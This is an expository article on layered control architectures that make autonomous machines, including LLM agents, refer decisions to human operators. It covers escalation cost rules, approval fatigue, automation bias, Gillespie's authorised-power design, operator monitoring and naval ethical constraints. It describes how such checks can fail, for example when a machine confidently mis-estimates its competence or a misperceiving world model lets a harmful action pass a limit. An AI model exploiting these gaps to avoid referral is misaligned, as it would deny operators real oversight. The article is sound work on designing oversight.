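# Layered architectures that limit autonomous machines and refer decisions to a human operator

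## Supervisory control and the decision to ask a human

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals, watches its progress and occasionally intervenes, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. The machine may be a robot arm on the sea floor, an unmanned aircraft or a program that writes software. Engineers often arrange many machines in a hierarchical architecture, in which each level gives tasks to the level below and reports to the level above, with a human operator at the top. Each machine may take certain actions on its own and must refer any others upwards. Until it gets an answer, it either waits or does something its designers consider safe. A referral gives a person the chance to stop a mistake, but it also takes up that person's time, delays the machine's work and may postpone a more important question from another machine.

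### Levels of automation and layers of command

Much of the early work concerned the sea floor. In the 1970s divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do one-off jobs on its own. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer might divide the control of a remote vehicle. The two can share a task by working on it at the same time, or they can trade it. In a trade, the computer has full control until the person takes it back or, in a referral, the computer hands it over.

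Their report also introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The middle levels matter most for referrals. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6 it picks an action and gives the human some time to stop it, and at level 7 it acts and then reports to the human. An operator who fails to answer therefore blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

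A system can automate one part of a job and leave another manual, which a single scale of automation doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to any degree. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with 30 people in which performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but only in normal operation. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse.

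Hierarchical control extends the arrangement to a tree of decision-making units, or nodes. Tasks flow down the tree, and readings and results flow up. Higher nodes plan over longer periods and generally do not override what a lower node decides within its own task. A referral goes up the tree like any other report, but it contains a decision that still has to be made. Designs differ in who may move control between the levels. Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, separate robots whose autonomy only the human can change from those that can change it themselves, alone or along with the human. A machine that refers decisions needs at least some ability to change its own autonomy.

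### What sets off a referral

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit, such as a spending cap, a boundary on a map, or a weapon the machine may not release. A machine's authorised power is the range of actions it may take within such limits without referring to its superior. A fixed limit can be applied without estimating the machine's competence, and anyone can check afterwards whether the machine kept to it. Its weakness is that it treats easy and hard cases alike.

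Uncertainty is a more selective trigger for asking a human. Contreras and colleagues describe a giant excavator that plans its own digging and asks an operator for help when it computes a low probability of success. High stakes are a separate reason to ask, since an action that nobody can undo may deserve human review even when the machine is almost sure of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI agents, combines these triggers in one rule. An agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so each can only add to the questions an agent asks. For example, an agent has to ask before permanently deleting a worthless file, even if it is certain about the deletion.

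Designers often defend a limit by saying that some action "requires human judgement", which can mean several things. The law may require a human to oversee the decision, however good the machine becomes. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and the EU AI Act as laws that call for human oversight. The reason can also be moral, because someone should answer for a death even if the machine would have chosen the same course. In *Delegation Architectures*, which discusses unmanned military vehicles that might use lethal force, Miller leaves the human supervisor with overall responsibility and the authority that goes with it.

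The human may also have information the machine lacks. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. A machine can search old records for such answers instead of asking, though records cannot supply legal authority or moral responsibility. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. If there is a 50% chance that they do, and each search has a 50% chance of finding an answer that is there, the probability of success falls with each failure, from 0.25 on the first search to 0.17 on the second and 0.10 on the third. At some point, asking the human becomes the better option.

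### When asking pays

Suppose that an action is wrong with probability p and that a wrong action costs C. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × C. If it asks, it pays k for the question, and the operator catches a share r of the wrong actions. The rest still go through, so the expected cost is k + (1 − r) × p × C. Asking is cheaper when this sum is below p × C, which simplifies to:

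r × p × C > k

Suppose a machine's action has a probability p = 0.01 of being wrong, an error causes a loss of C = 1,000, and asking the operator causes a loss of k = 5. An operator who catches 80% of the errors prevents an average loss of 8 per question, so the machine should ask. If the operator catches only 20%, asking prevents an average loss of 2, and the machine would do better to go ahead alone. Only the operator's catch rate, r, differs between the two cases, and the break-even point is r = 0.5.

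If the operator is perfect, the condition simplifies to p > k/C. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the equivalent rule that a language model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − k/C, which is 99.5% with the numbers above. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for a fallible superior. In his model, a small language model can hand its task to a larger one that is right with probability q. Once the small model has finished its own answer, it should hand over the task if its chance of being right is below q − k/C. The larger model redoes the task instead of checking a proposal, but the result matches the general rule above with r = 1 − (1 − q)/p. In the worked example, q would have to exceed 99.5% to justify asking. If the superior errs more often than the machine, r is negative and asking does harm even when k = 0.

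All of these versions assume a good estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in such cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so readily that the fitted value was above 100%. These runs specified no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that swaps one model for another may change its referral rate drastically without changing any rule.

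Without the hint, the models overrated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. When the prompt stated that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, and the model had room to reason, the share of correct decisions rose from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning brought the Qwen model close to 100% when the hint supplied the accuracy, and to about 84% when it did not. All eight models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures will become outdated, but the pattern suggests that a model can learn the arithmetic fairly easily and that estimating p is harder. Shaikh reaches a similar view by proof. Errors in the machine's estimate of its own competence bound the excess loss of a referral policy, and the worst cases occur when the machine is confidently wrong, because it then does not ask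 a human.

### What the cost rule leaves out

An operator can also refuse a sound action. If the operator refuses 2 in every 100 sound actions, and each of these refusals causes a loss of 100, the average loss is about 2 per question, which reduces the careful operator's margin in the example from 3 to 1.

The rule also treats k as fixed, although waiting time grows with load. In the simplest textbook queue, a question that takes one minute to answer is finished after two minutes on average if the operator is busy half the time, after ten minutes at 90% and after twenty at 95%. Wang and colleagues model these delays in more detail, with separate penalties for the interruption, the answer and each period of delay, and with several agents sharing one person who is available only part of the time. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since the answer may arrive while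 it works. No ranking that scores each agent separately gives the best order of answers, because the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and its penalties were 18% to 31% lower on average than those of three standard rules across 864 synthetic cases. However, the model assumes that the operator always answers correctly.

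Those errors probably matter more, because r, the share of errors the operator catches, tends to fall as questions multiply. Suppose a machine refers 100 risky actions a day, each with a 1% chance of error (p = 0.01), and the operator catches 80% of errors. On average, the operator catches 0.8 of the one error expected each day. A cautious designer then adds referrals for 900 safer actions with p = 0.0005, which raises the expected errors to 1.45. If the extra load lowers r to 0.2, the operator catches only 0.29 errors a day. These numbers are invented, but they show how needless referrals can let real errors through. This approval fatigue has been measured in users of coding agents, who answer permission prompts all day.

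### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Even a rested operator may approve a proposal without checking it. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People can then overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error). Requests for approval encourage commission errors in particular because they include a proposal.

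The effect can be very large. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Taken as values of r, 0.198 and 0.455 are both below the break-even point in the worked example, although the comparison is rough because those suggestions were wrong far more often than one time in a hundred. Rarer errors may well be harder to catch, because according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to notice a mistake when the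 system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced the trouble to the tasks that automation leaves to the operator. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and the operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring, and Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. Another is taking over in an emergency, with skills that have decayed from disuse and without a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build up that picture. The hardest task is judging the decisions of a computer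 that was installed because it decides better than the operator, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and an operator who receives a referral is often in this position.

Her remedies include hands-on control for part of each shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where this is less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that they should not build the plant. Her short paper draws on process plants and flight decks and contains few measurements, though the 30-person experiment supports its claims about takeover. The paper complicates the case for asking operators fewer questions, because frequent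 alarms keep them in practice even though too many questions wear them out. A system that hardly ever needs help may require the most operator training.

### Delegation through agreed plays

Settling more questions in advance also reduces the number a machine has to ask. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to machines as they do to human subordinates, and Miller's group built an interface called Playbook, modeled on a sports team's book of plays. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) describes a play as a simple label for a goal and a partly constrained set of methods. The subordinate may do anything that counts as an instance of the play, and the person who calls it can add instructions when there is time or reason to.

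*Delegation Architectures* gives the example of a play called "Airfield Denial" for a team of unmanned combat aircraft. The operator selects the play and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planning software has the mission's approach, attack and departure phases built in, and it fills in the rest of the plan. In the prototype, as few as five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft. The operator can also specify the approach in detail, down to formation and altitude. If no plan fits the instructions, for instance because the targets lie beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software has to report that. Whether the supervisor hands over a goal, a plan, a set of prohibitions or a set of required steps, the subordinate must comply if possible and report if it can't.

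Delegating to a machine is difficult because supervisors leave much unstated. Human subordinates share a background of rules and priorities that Miller calls the "backplane", and they check back when an order conflicts with it, as a pilot would if a mission left no fuel for the return. Machines have only the parts of that background built into them, such as a fuel warning or an automatic return when the radio link drops. Miller concedes that in any moderately complex system the mix of explicit instructions and background assumptions can produce unexpected results. After an operator calls a play, the machine may therefore not ask a question when it should, because its action technically complies with the play.

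## Authorised power in the 4D/RCS architecture

Tony Gillespie, a systems engineer at University College London, starts his design from a written list of each machine's authorised power, whereas Playbook leaves some of the operator's wishes unstated. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) applies this idea to teams in which software keeps moving tasks between people and machines, as it might at an airport or in a distribution network. The design builds on 4D/RCS, a reference architecture that NIST, the US standards institute, developed for unmanned military vehicles.

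### Tracing every action to a person

Gillespie's main requirement comes from the law. If the team causes harm, an enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for each decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. Software that learns makes this difficult, because neither its designers nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Gillespie asks whether a person or organisation can be liable for every action of such a team. He also asks what guidance would make the division of responsibility clear to everyone involved, including regulators, and how the people who might be liable could come to trust the system enough to work with it. He uses the hierarchy to address liability and guidance. For trust, he relies on hard limits for every machine and an interface that shows the operator which options the machines considered.

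One of his legal sources is a review of automated vehicles by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reform to government. He reports that they consider autonomy levels legally meaningless, because a vehicle is either autonomous or it is not, and different laws apply in each case. These are the six levels that the engineering association SAE International uses to classify driving automation. The Commissions' own position is milder. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their joint report, borrows much of the SAE's vocabulary but ties none of its recommendations to a level. The full report notes that the SAE calls its own scheme "technical rather than legal". A level records what the designers intended, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it, so a court could hardly base liability on it.

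The Commissions recommended a single legal threshold instead of levels. When a feature that a regulator has authorised as self-driving is switched on, the person in the driving seat is no longer the driver. This "user-in-charge" has immunity from prosecution for offences such as speeding and dangerous driving, and the company that sought the vehicle's authorisation answers to a regulator for how the vehicle drives. People are bad at passive monitoring, as Bainbridge warned, so the Commissions did not want the law to blame them for missing a problem once their attention has wandered.

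The car can still refer the driving to its user through a "transition demand". The user must be able to see, hear and feel the signal, and have enough time to take in the situation. If nobody responds, the car must reduce the danger itself, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane. The Commissions found no clear evidence on how much time people need. Some reviews suggested that ten seconds may be enough. A car at 70 mph travels about 310 metres in that time. The user does not have to respond to anything else, even a burst tyre, so under this scheme the company is responsible if the car fails to issue a demand when it should.

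Gillespie had already applied his method to cars with his colleague Steve Hailes. His short account of that work, *How to engineer self-driving cars with risk and responsibility in mind* (Self Driving Cars 360), separates a decision from the authority to act on it. A cruise control both chooses a speed and changes it, because the driver has given it that authority and can take it back. A satnav chooses a route, but only the driver has the authority to follow it. A component that lacks authority can look for new information, go into a fail-safe mode, or refer the decision to a node that has the authority, which need not be the driver.

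His example is an autonomous car behind another car that is pulling out to pass a parked one, with traffic coming the other way. The autonomous car is already running late, and stopping would delay it further. If it follows the other car, it may have to break the speed limit. The architecture cannot determine which option is better. But someone has to decide before the journey whether the car may ever exceed the limit, and an enquiry can later establish who made that decision.

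### Nodes and levels

NIST has worked on the Real-time Control System (RCS) since the 1980s. 4D/RCS combines it with a German approach to machine vision, and the US Army's Demo III programme used 4D/RCS for vehicles that drove themselves across miles of difficult off-road terrain. The full military hierarchy runs from the servos that move single actuators up to a battalion with 160 or more vehicles. In Demo III, the level just above the servos planned half a second ahead on a map with a range of five metres. Each level was supposed to replan within about a tenth of its planning period, or 50 milliseconds for this one. No human can answer a question that fast, so designers have to decide in advance what authority the machine has over such actions.

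Every node has the same parts, whether it is a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. Sensory processing interprets incoming data and passes the results up. The world model represents the node's surroundings in as much detail as its level needs and predicts the consequences of possible actions. Value judgement compares these predictions with the node's success criteria and ranks the options. The behaviour generator acts on the result, usually by giving goals and success criteria to the nodes below. Nodes on the same level share a knowledge database. Because the parts correspond to a model of human decision-making, a designer can replace a person with a machine without redrawing the hierarchy. In earlier work on weapons, Gillespie made this replacement step by step.

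Authorised power sits in the behaviour generator. Gillespie's definition ends with the words "no other actions being allowed", so a machine must ask the operator before doing anything its designers did not foresee. If the designers had only listed prohibitions, the machine could do such things without asking. The rule also covers harmless actions, and each one the designers did not foresee may lead to a needless referral.

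Gillespie's version has five levels. Level 1 is the operator, always a single person, whom he calls the Team Leader. The Team Leader sets the goals and priorities and is responsible for what the team does. Level 2 is the human-machine interface, which turns the goals into instructions. It presents problems to the Team Leader only when the machines can't handle them, along with the options they considered. Level 3 is a single automated task manager that assigns people and machines to tasks. It is the lowest level with a view of all the tasks, and its world model also includes factors outside them, such as maintenance and staff holidays. Each node at Level 4 manages one task. Level 5 consists of the resources that do the work, which can be complex machines with their own AI.

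Suppose two tasks need the same forklift on Thursday morning. If neither Level 4 node has the authority to take the forklift from the other, they report the conflict to Level 3, which changes one deadline or finds another forklift. The Team Leader is told only if Level 3 can't resolve the conflict within its own authority.

Each node reports to exactly one superior. Readings can go from any level directly to any higher one, so the Team Leader can look up the temperature of a single motor, but commands must pass through the chain of behaviour generators, which work out the consequences of a request and report back.

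Some teams don't fit this structure neatly. If Level 4 nodes may swap resources among themselves, the task manager has less to do, but the task manager's world model may no longer match what is happening. In a small team, the Team Leader may have to manage individual tasks as well, working at Levels 1 and 4 at once. Gillespie suggests a temporary substitute chain of command for such cases, or letting the lower-level task wait while machines deal with the results.

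### How a node reaches a decision

A node that receives new instructions goes through the following steps:

1. It checks that the task lies within its authorised power.
2. It draws up one or more plans, and the world model compares them with current conditions and predicts their effects on workloads and resources. This gives N sets of consequences.
3. Value judgement assesses M of these options, where M is at most N, and ranks them by criteria from the superior node or the knowledge database.
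4. The behaviour generator checks the chosen option against the node's authorised power. If the node may carry it out, it accepts the plan, instructs the nodes below and updates the database.
5. If not, the node tries another option.
6. If it may not carry out any of them, it puts a fail-safe plan into effect and informs its superior.

The superior then has to reconsider its own options by the same procedure. If it finds nothing acceptable either, the problem moves up another level and eventually reaches the Team Leader.

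In effect, the node carries out the best option it has permission for. This reduces referrals, but the Team Leader may never learn of a much better option just outside the limits. In the overtaking example, a car that may stop but may not speed will stop, and it won't refer the decision unless the delay breaks one of its success criteria. Gillespie partly addresses this by recommending that value judgement and the behaviour generator contain triggers for certain critical actions. These would start an enquiry by the Team Leader before the machine acts, even if the action is within its authority.

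Gillespie argues that the limits on all the nodes add up to a limit on the whole team, but this is true only if each limit is set with the others in mind. If five machines may each draw 3 kilowatts from a supply that can deliver 12, all five can start at once without exceeding their authority, and the supply will fail. In Gillespie's design, nodes on the same level compare their plans, and the level above settles any conflict they can't, so the nodes should detect this overload. A harm that no database records is harder to detect. For example, five delivery vehicles might each be allowed to stop in the same street, where together they would block an ambulance.

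The level above a node may also change the node's authorised power temporarily, if that level's own predictions allow it. That level may be a machine, so one machine could widen another's authority without a human knowing. Gillespie does not explain whether a level may grant more authority than it has itself. An enquiry into an accident would at least need a record of which limits applied at the time and who or what had set them.

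### Machine learning and the final check

Gillespie warns that an AI system will always generate some solution, which society or an accident enquiry may consider unreasonable. Learning can also cause confusion inside the hierarchy. If a component's behaviour changes as it learns, a higher node may send it a request based on its old behaviour, and both nodes then have to diagnose the problem.

He therefore confines each learning algorithm to a single node. There it can interpret sensor data, look for signs of overload, estimate consequences from past cases or rank the options, although the level above may need to confirm the ranking. Any plan it proposes becomes one of the N options. The behaviour generator then checks the chosen option against the same limits, whether or not a learning algorithm proposed it.

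This only works if the check is predictable, so Gillespie concludes that machine learning can go into every part of a node except the behaviour generator. If the check always gives the same output for the same input, engineers can test it beforehand and an enquiry can repeat it afterwards. But he also writes that the behaviour generator could include comparison tools developed with AI techniques, as long as thorough testing ensures that they do not evolve after installation. The two statements are compatible if the ban covers only software that goes on learning in use. Freezing a neural network makes it repeatable, but it is still much harder to verify than a numerical speed limit, because it may consistently give the wrong output in a situation that nobody tested.

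There is a bigger gap before the final check. The behaviour generator judges an option by the consequences the world model predicts, and the world model may contain machine learning. Suppose a vehicle may not pass within two metres of a person. If its vision system mistakes a child for a litter bin, the planned path appears to break no rule, so the check approves it. The check has worked correctly, but the decision is not referred to the operator. Gillespie claims that actions from a learning algorithm "cannot exceed predetermined safe limits". This is convincing for a limit on something the machine can measure directly, such as its own speed, but much less so for a rule about people, whom it first has to recognise. Critics of 4D/RCS have made the related objection that the vehicle plans on a model of the world, and the world may have changed by the time it acts.

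### A carebot, a rover and a pilot

The most detailed of Gillespie's three examples is a carebot, a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. A health care provider leases out and maintains the robot, and the elderly person is the Team Leader. When the robot offers an approved medicine, the person may refuse it, and forcing them to take it would legally be assault. If they refuse, Level 2 instructs the robot to offer the medicine again in five minutes. After several refusals, the situation needs a medical judgement, so the system alerts someone outside the home. Gillespie calls this alert the fail-safe mode.

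Referrals in the architecture normally go up to the Team Leader. Here the Team Leader's own decisions trigger the referral, which goes to a medical professional outside the team. The patient keeps the right to refuse but loses some privacy, and Gillespie includes confidentiality among the things the software must consider when deciding whom to alert. Responsibility is also less clear than in the general design. Holding patients liable because a robot failed to report them would make little sense, so the provider or the manufacturer would presumably be responsible for a late alert.

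Someone also has to choose how many refusals the robot accepts before it calls for help. Suppose a patient is due four doses a day and turns down 30% of offers for no medical reason, perhaps because they are busy. A robot that calls after one refusal would make about 36 needless calls in a 30-day month. One that waits for three refusals would make only about three, assuming that each refusal is independent of the last. Someone who has just said no is probably more likely to say no again, so the number would be higher. But with the longer wait, a patient who refuses because of confusion or illness gets help ten minutes later. Whether ten minutes matters depends on the medicine, and an engineer can't decide that alone.

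The carebot's interface is also difficult because it may have to meet the requirements for safety-critical software if it calls the emergency services. Gillespie describes these requirements as "a very high standard for an evolving model of an individual".

Gillespie's second example is a planetary rover that works alone for long periods and then supports visiting astronauts. Its Team Leader can be on Earth or on the planet. He assumes that protocols will stop anyone on Earth from sending instructions while an astronaut is in charge, so that there is still only one responsible person. The rover has to diagnose its own faults from incomplete information and rearrange its functions to work around them. After a software update, it runs performance tests and sends the results to Earth and to the astronauts, who can check them before relying on the rover.

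In the remaining example, a pilot is about to release a weapon at a target that software has identified. The main problems are distinguishing targets from civilian objects and keeping a reliable link to the weapon, so that someone controls it throughout. Gillespie notes that similar issues apply to vehicles.

### Who writes the limits

Gillespie acknowledges that his design makes the person who specifies what a node must pass to a higher level responsible for safety. That person has to anticipate the situations the node will face well enough to say which actions are acceptable in them. Gillespie considers this manageable for a single node with a defined function, and it probably is for a robot arm with a maximum force.

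The final check is in effect whether the consequences of an action are reasonable, and Gillespie stresses that "reasonable" is a legal and societal term that engineering does not define. At the lower levels, engineers can usually replace it with technical bounds that prevent physical harm or interference with more important tasks. This is harder from Level 3 upwards, where the limits involve interpreting laws and regulations. AI could help to interpret these, but then the safeguard would no longer be deterministic. Gillespie wants lawyers, social scientists and engineers to turn the softer limits into fixed ones over several rounds. In 2022 he thought the machine learning of the time was unlikely to meet a legal challenge.

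Traceability can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. The Team Leader can inspect the information behind any decision, but Gillespie concedes that nobody could query every decision before the machine acts. If a harmful action had no trigger, the records will show that the Team Leader had access to all the information and didn't look at it. The Law Commissions avoided this outcome for self-driving cars by making a company responsible. Gillespie's requirement allows the same solution, since the responsible person may work for the supplier, but designers could also meet it by naming an operator who had little chance of preventing the harm.

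A list of permitted actions does not cover every referral either, because Gillespie also wants the task manager to refer actions whose outcome is uncertain. He warns that people will stop trusting the system unless false alarms are rare, and he expects this to require AI that works mainly from uncertain data. Suppose a team takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten need a human, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless ones. The operator then gets about 109 questions a day, 100 of them unnecessary. For half of the questions to be necessary, the software would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless actions. The architecture has a firm rule for actions outside a node's authority, but it does not specify how to recognise a permitted action that is about to go wrong.

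If the Team Leader doesn't trust a node, Gillespie's remedy is to reduce its authorised power so that its doubtful actions are referred for review. This is useful because the limits can be tight at first and loosened with experience, but a nervous operator could easily cause too many referrals. The paper is a design study and reports no experiment, so how operators would use authorised power in practice is unknown. The Demo III vehicles showed that the hierarchy can steer a machine across rough ground, but they were not a test of whether authorised power prevents accidents or whether an enquiry could use it to find the person responsible for one.

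### Monitoring the operator's workload

The design depends on the operator having time to think, and Gillespie makes Level 2 responsible for checking this. The interface monitors the Team Leader's response times and other signs of their mental and physical state. It could also use machine learning to learn how a particular person behaves when overloaded. If the workload seems excessive, the interface informs the Team Leader and the task manager and presents ways of reducing it. The task manager can suggest changes, but only the Team Leader can make them.

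Engineers call this operator state monitoring. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a conceptual analysis from the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, Vogl (2026) points out that detecting a change in an operator does not establish what the change means, that harm will follow, or that stepping in would help. The same physiological signals may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a sensor fault. An operator may also answer slowly because of overload or because the question deserves careful thought. In the second case, a system that responded by sending the operator fewer questions would weaken oversight that was working.

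The experiments that Vogl reviews support this caution. Lagu, Landry and Yoo compared different triggers for moving tasks between a person and a machine. Heart rate triggered more changes than performance did, and the benefits varied by task. Hamann and Carstengerdes found physiological signs of fatigue during simulated flights, although performance stayed relatively stable. A monitor that reacted to those signs might have interrupted people who were coping.

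Vogl proposes a six-layer architecture. The first three layers collect the signals, assess their quality, and compare them with the operator's normal responses and the current task. The fourth tries to infer the operator's mental state, the fifth forecasts a specific operational problem, and the sixth decides whether to act. The evidence must pass a check at each of the first five layers before it can influence the next. If the system can't distinguish between mental states, it can skip the fourth layer and predict the problem directly from the signals and the context, provided its designers have validated this route separately.

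Vogl illustrates this with a hypothetical pilot flying an instrument approach by hand. The system predicts whether the aircraft will drift too far sideways in the 30 seconds around the moment it picks up the runway's guidance signal. At first, the pilot's head movements spoil the brain-wave recording, so the system discards the affected data. The other sensors show moderately raised activity, but this is normal for an approach and the flying is accurate, so the system does nothing. Then the pilot's gaze narrows, radio replies slow down and the steering becomes less steady. The system still can't distinguish fatigue from workload or extra effort, and it doesn't label the pilot's state. But it does forecast an excessive deviation, so it postpones a minor reminder due at the busiest moment. It has no authority to take over the controls, however certain the forecast is.

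Gillespie shows some of the same restraint in an interface that leaves workload decisions to the Team Leader. But a warning about overload gives an overloaded person one more thing to read. Vogl describes a further risk, that a system that learns an individual's habits and keeps updating its baseline may gradually come to treat fatigue as normal. Vogl also insists that the lack of a reliable forecast is not evidence that the operator is fine. A hierarchy would therefore need a separate rule for referrals that arrive when nobody knows whether the operator is fit to answer them, and Gillespie does not provide one.

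Nobody has tested Vogl's architecture either. Vogl suggests comparing it with simpler systems that use the same sensors and predictions, and accepts that its extra complexity is not justified unless it improves decisions or results.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, designers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to understand and monitor the system, intervene in its operation and override it.

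These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before that date and postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety legislation regulates. If a carebot counts as such a product, its manufacturer has until the later date.

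Article 14 does not specify which decisions a machine must refer. Authorised power could be one way to comply, because it gives the overseer specific decisions to make and records them. But a system that a person can watch and stop might also comply without referring any decisions to that person.

The article names automation bias and requires oversight measures to enable people to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This is a serious weakness if the problem is the number of referrals, because an operator with a hundred questions to answer in an hour may understand automation bias and still have no time to check the proposals.

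The strictest rule concerns biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. According to the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight*, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 80% of the wrong matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 96%. However, both see the same proposal from the machine, so if one misses a wrong match, the other is more likely to miss it too, and the real figure is probably lower.

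## Naval robots that need permission to use force

Radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact with its operator for hours. If it carries weapons, someone has to decide before launch what it may do during that time. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has worked on such vehicles since the early 1990s. According to the project's web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, commanders should be able to trust that a vehicle will do what they tell it and nothing they forbid.

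### A submarine crew in software

*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes the three levels of the group's Rational Behavior Model, which dates from 1993 and copies the chain of command on a manned submarine. The execution level does the work of the enlisted crew, such as moving the rudders and setting the engine speed, and must react in real time. The tactical level, which corresponds to the officers on watch, combines these actions into behaviours such as following a route or searching an area. It also maintains the vehicle's model of its surroundings, so a breach of an ethical limit first shows up there. The strategic level takes the place of the commanding officer and chooses the next goal.

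The strategic level has no map and doesn't track time continuously, whereas every node in 4D/RCS has its own world model. The tactical level reports only that the current goal has succeeded, has failed, or can't be pursued further without breaking an ethical constraint. Because the strategic level handles so little information, it is much easier to check than a program that responds directly to sonar readings.

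The group first tried a more ambitious design, according to *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report that the school produced with the missile maker Raytheon. Phoenix, a vehicle about six feet long, went to sea in the mid-1990s with a separate workstation that ran reasoning software in the logic language Prolog, because its designers assumed that only artificial intelligence could replace a captain. It worked well, but the researchers later realised that nobody can prove in general that a mission controlled by such reasoning is correct.

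Its successor, Aries, used a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The researchers could check every possible outcome of an Aries mission to confirm that the vehicle would do what they intended. Neither vehicle's software contained ethical constraints. When the group began adding them in the 2010s, it needed a third outcome besides success and failure, the exception.

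### Checking the orders before launch

A mission in this scheme is a set of phases, each with a goal and three possible outcomes. Success leads to the next phase, and failure leads to a phase for troubleshooting or recovery. After an exception, the vehicle holds or awaits further instructions. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) shows such a mission for a vehicle that searches for a sailor who has fallen overboard and stays nearby until a ship arrives. If its hardware or software fails, the vehicle runs a diagnosis, reports the problem and waits for instructions.

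The rescue mission has eight phases, each with three possible outcomes. If the phases simply ran in sequence, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 possible histories, and a computer could go through all of them in moments. But a vehicle that returns to searching after every failure might loop forever, so each loop needs a stopping rule, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a minimum battery charge.

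People can test the orders before any robot runs them. The program presents a goal, a person answers with one of the three outcomes, and the program presents the next goal. After they have tested every path this way, a senior mission specialist approves the orders and can reasonably accept legal responsibility for any errors in them.

The same orders also include ethical limits. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues give the examples of no-fly zones, time limits and permissions the vehicle needs before it continues. The researchers write the orders in a command language that both people and vehicles can read. Standard software can check the syntax, but Brutzman, Davis and colleagues note in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* that orders with perfect syntax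 can still contradict each other or omit a necessary step. The researchers therefore also translate the orders into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of goals, constraints and vehicles and the relations between them, which software can search for such mistakes. For example, a search could look for any attack phase that doesn't require permission.

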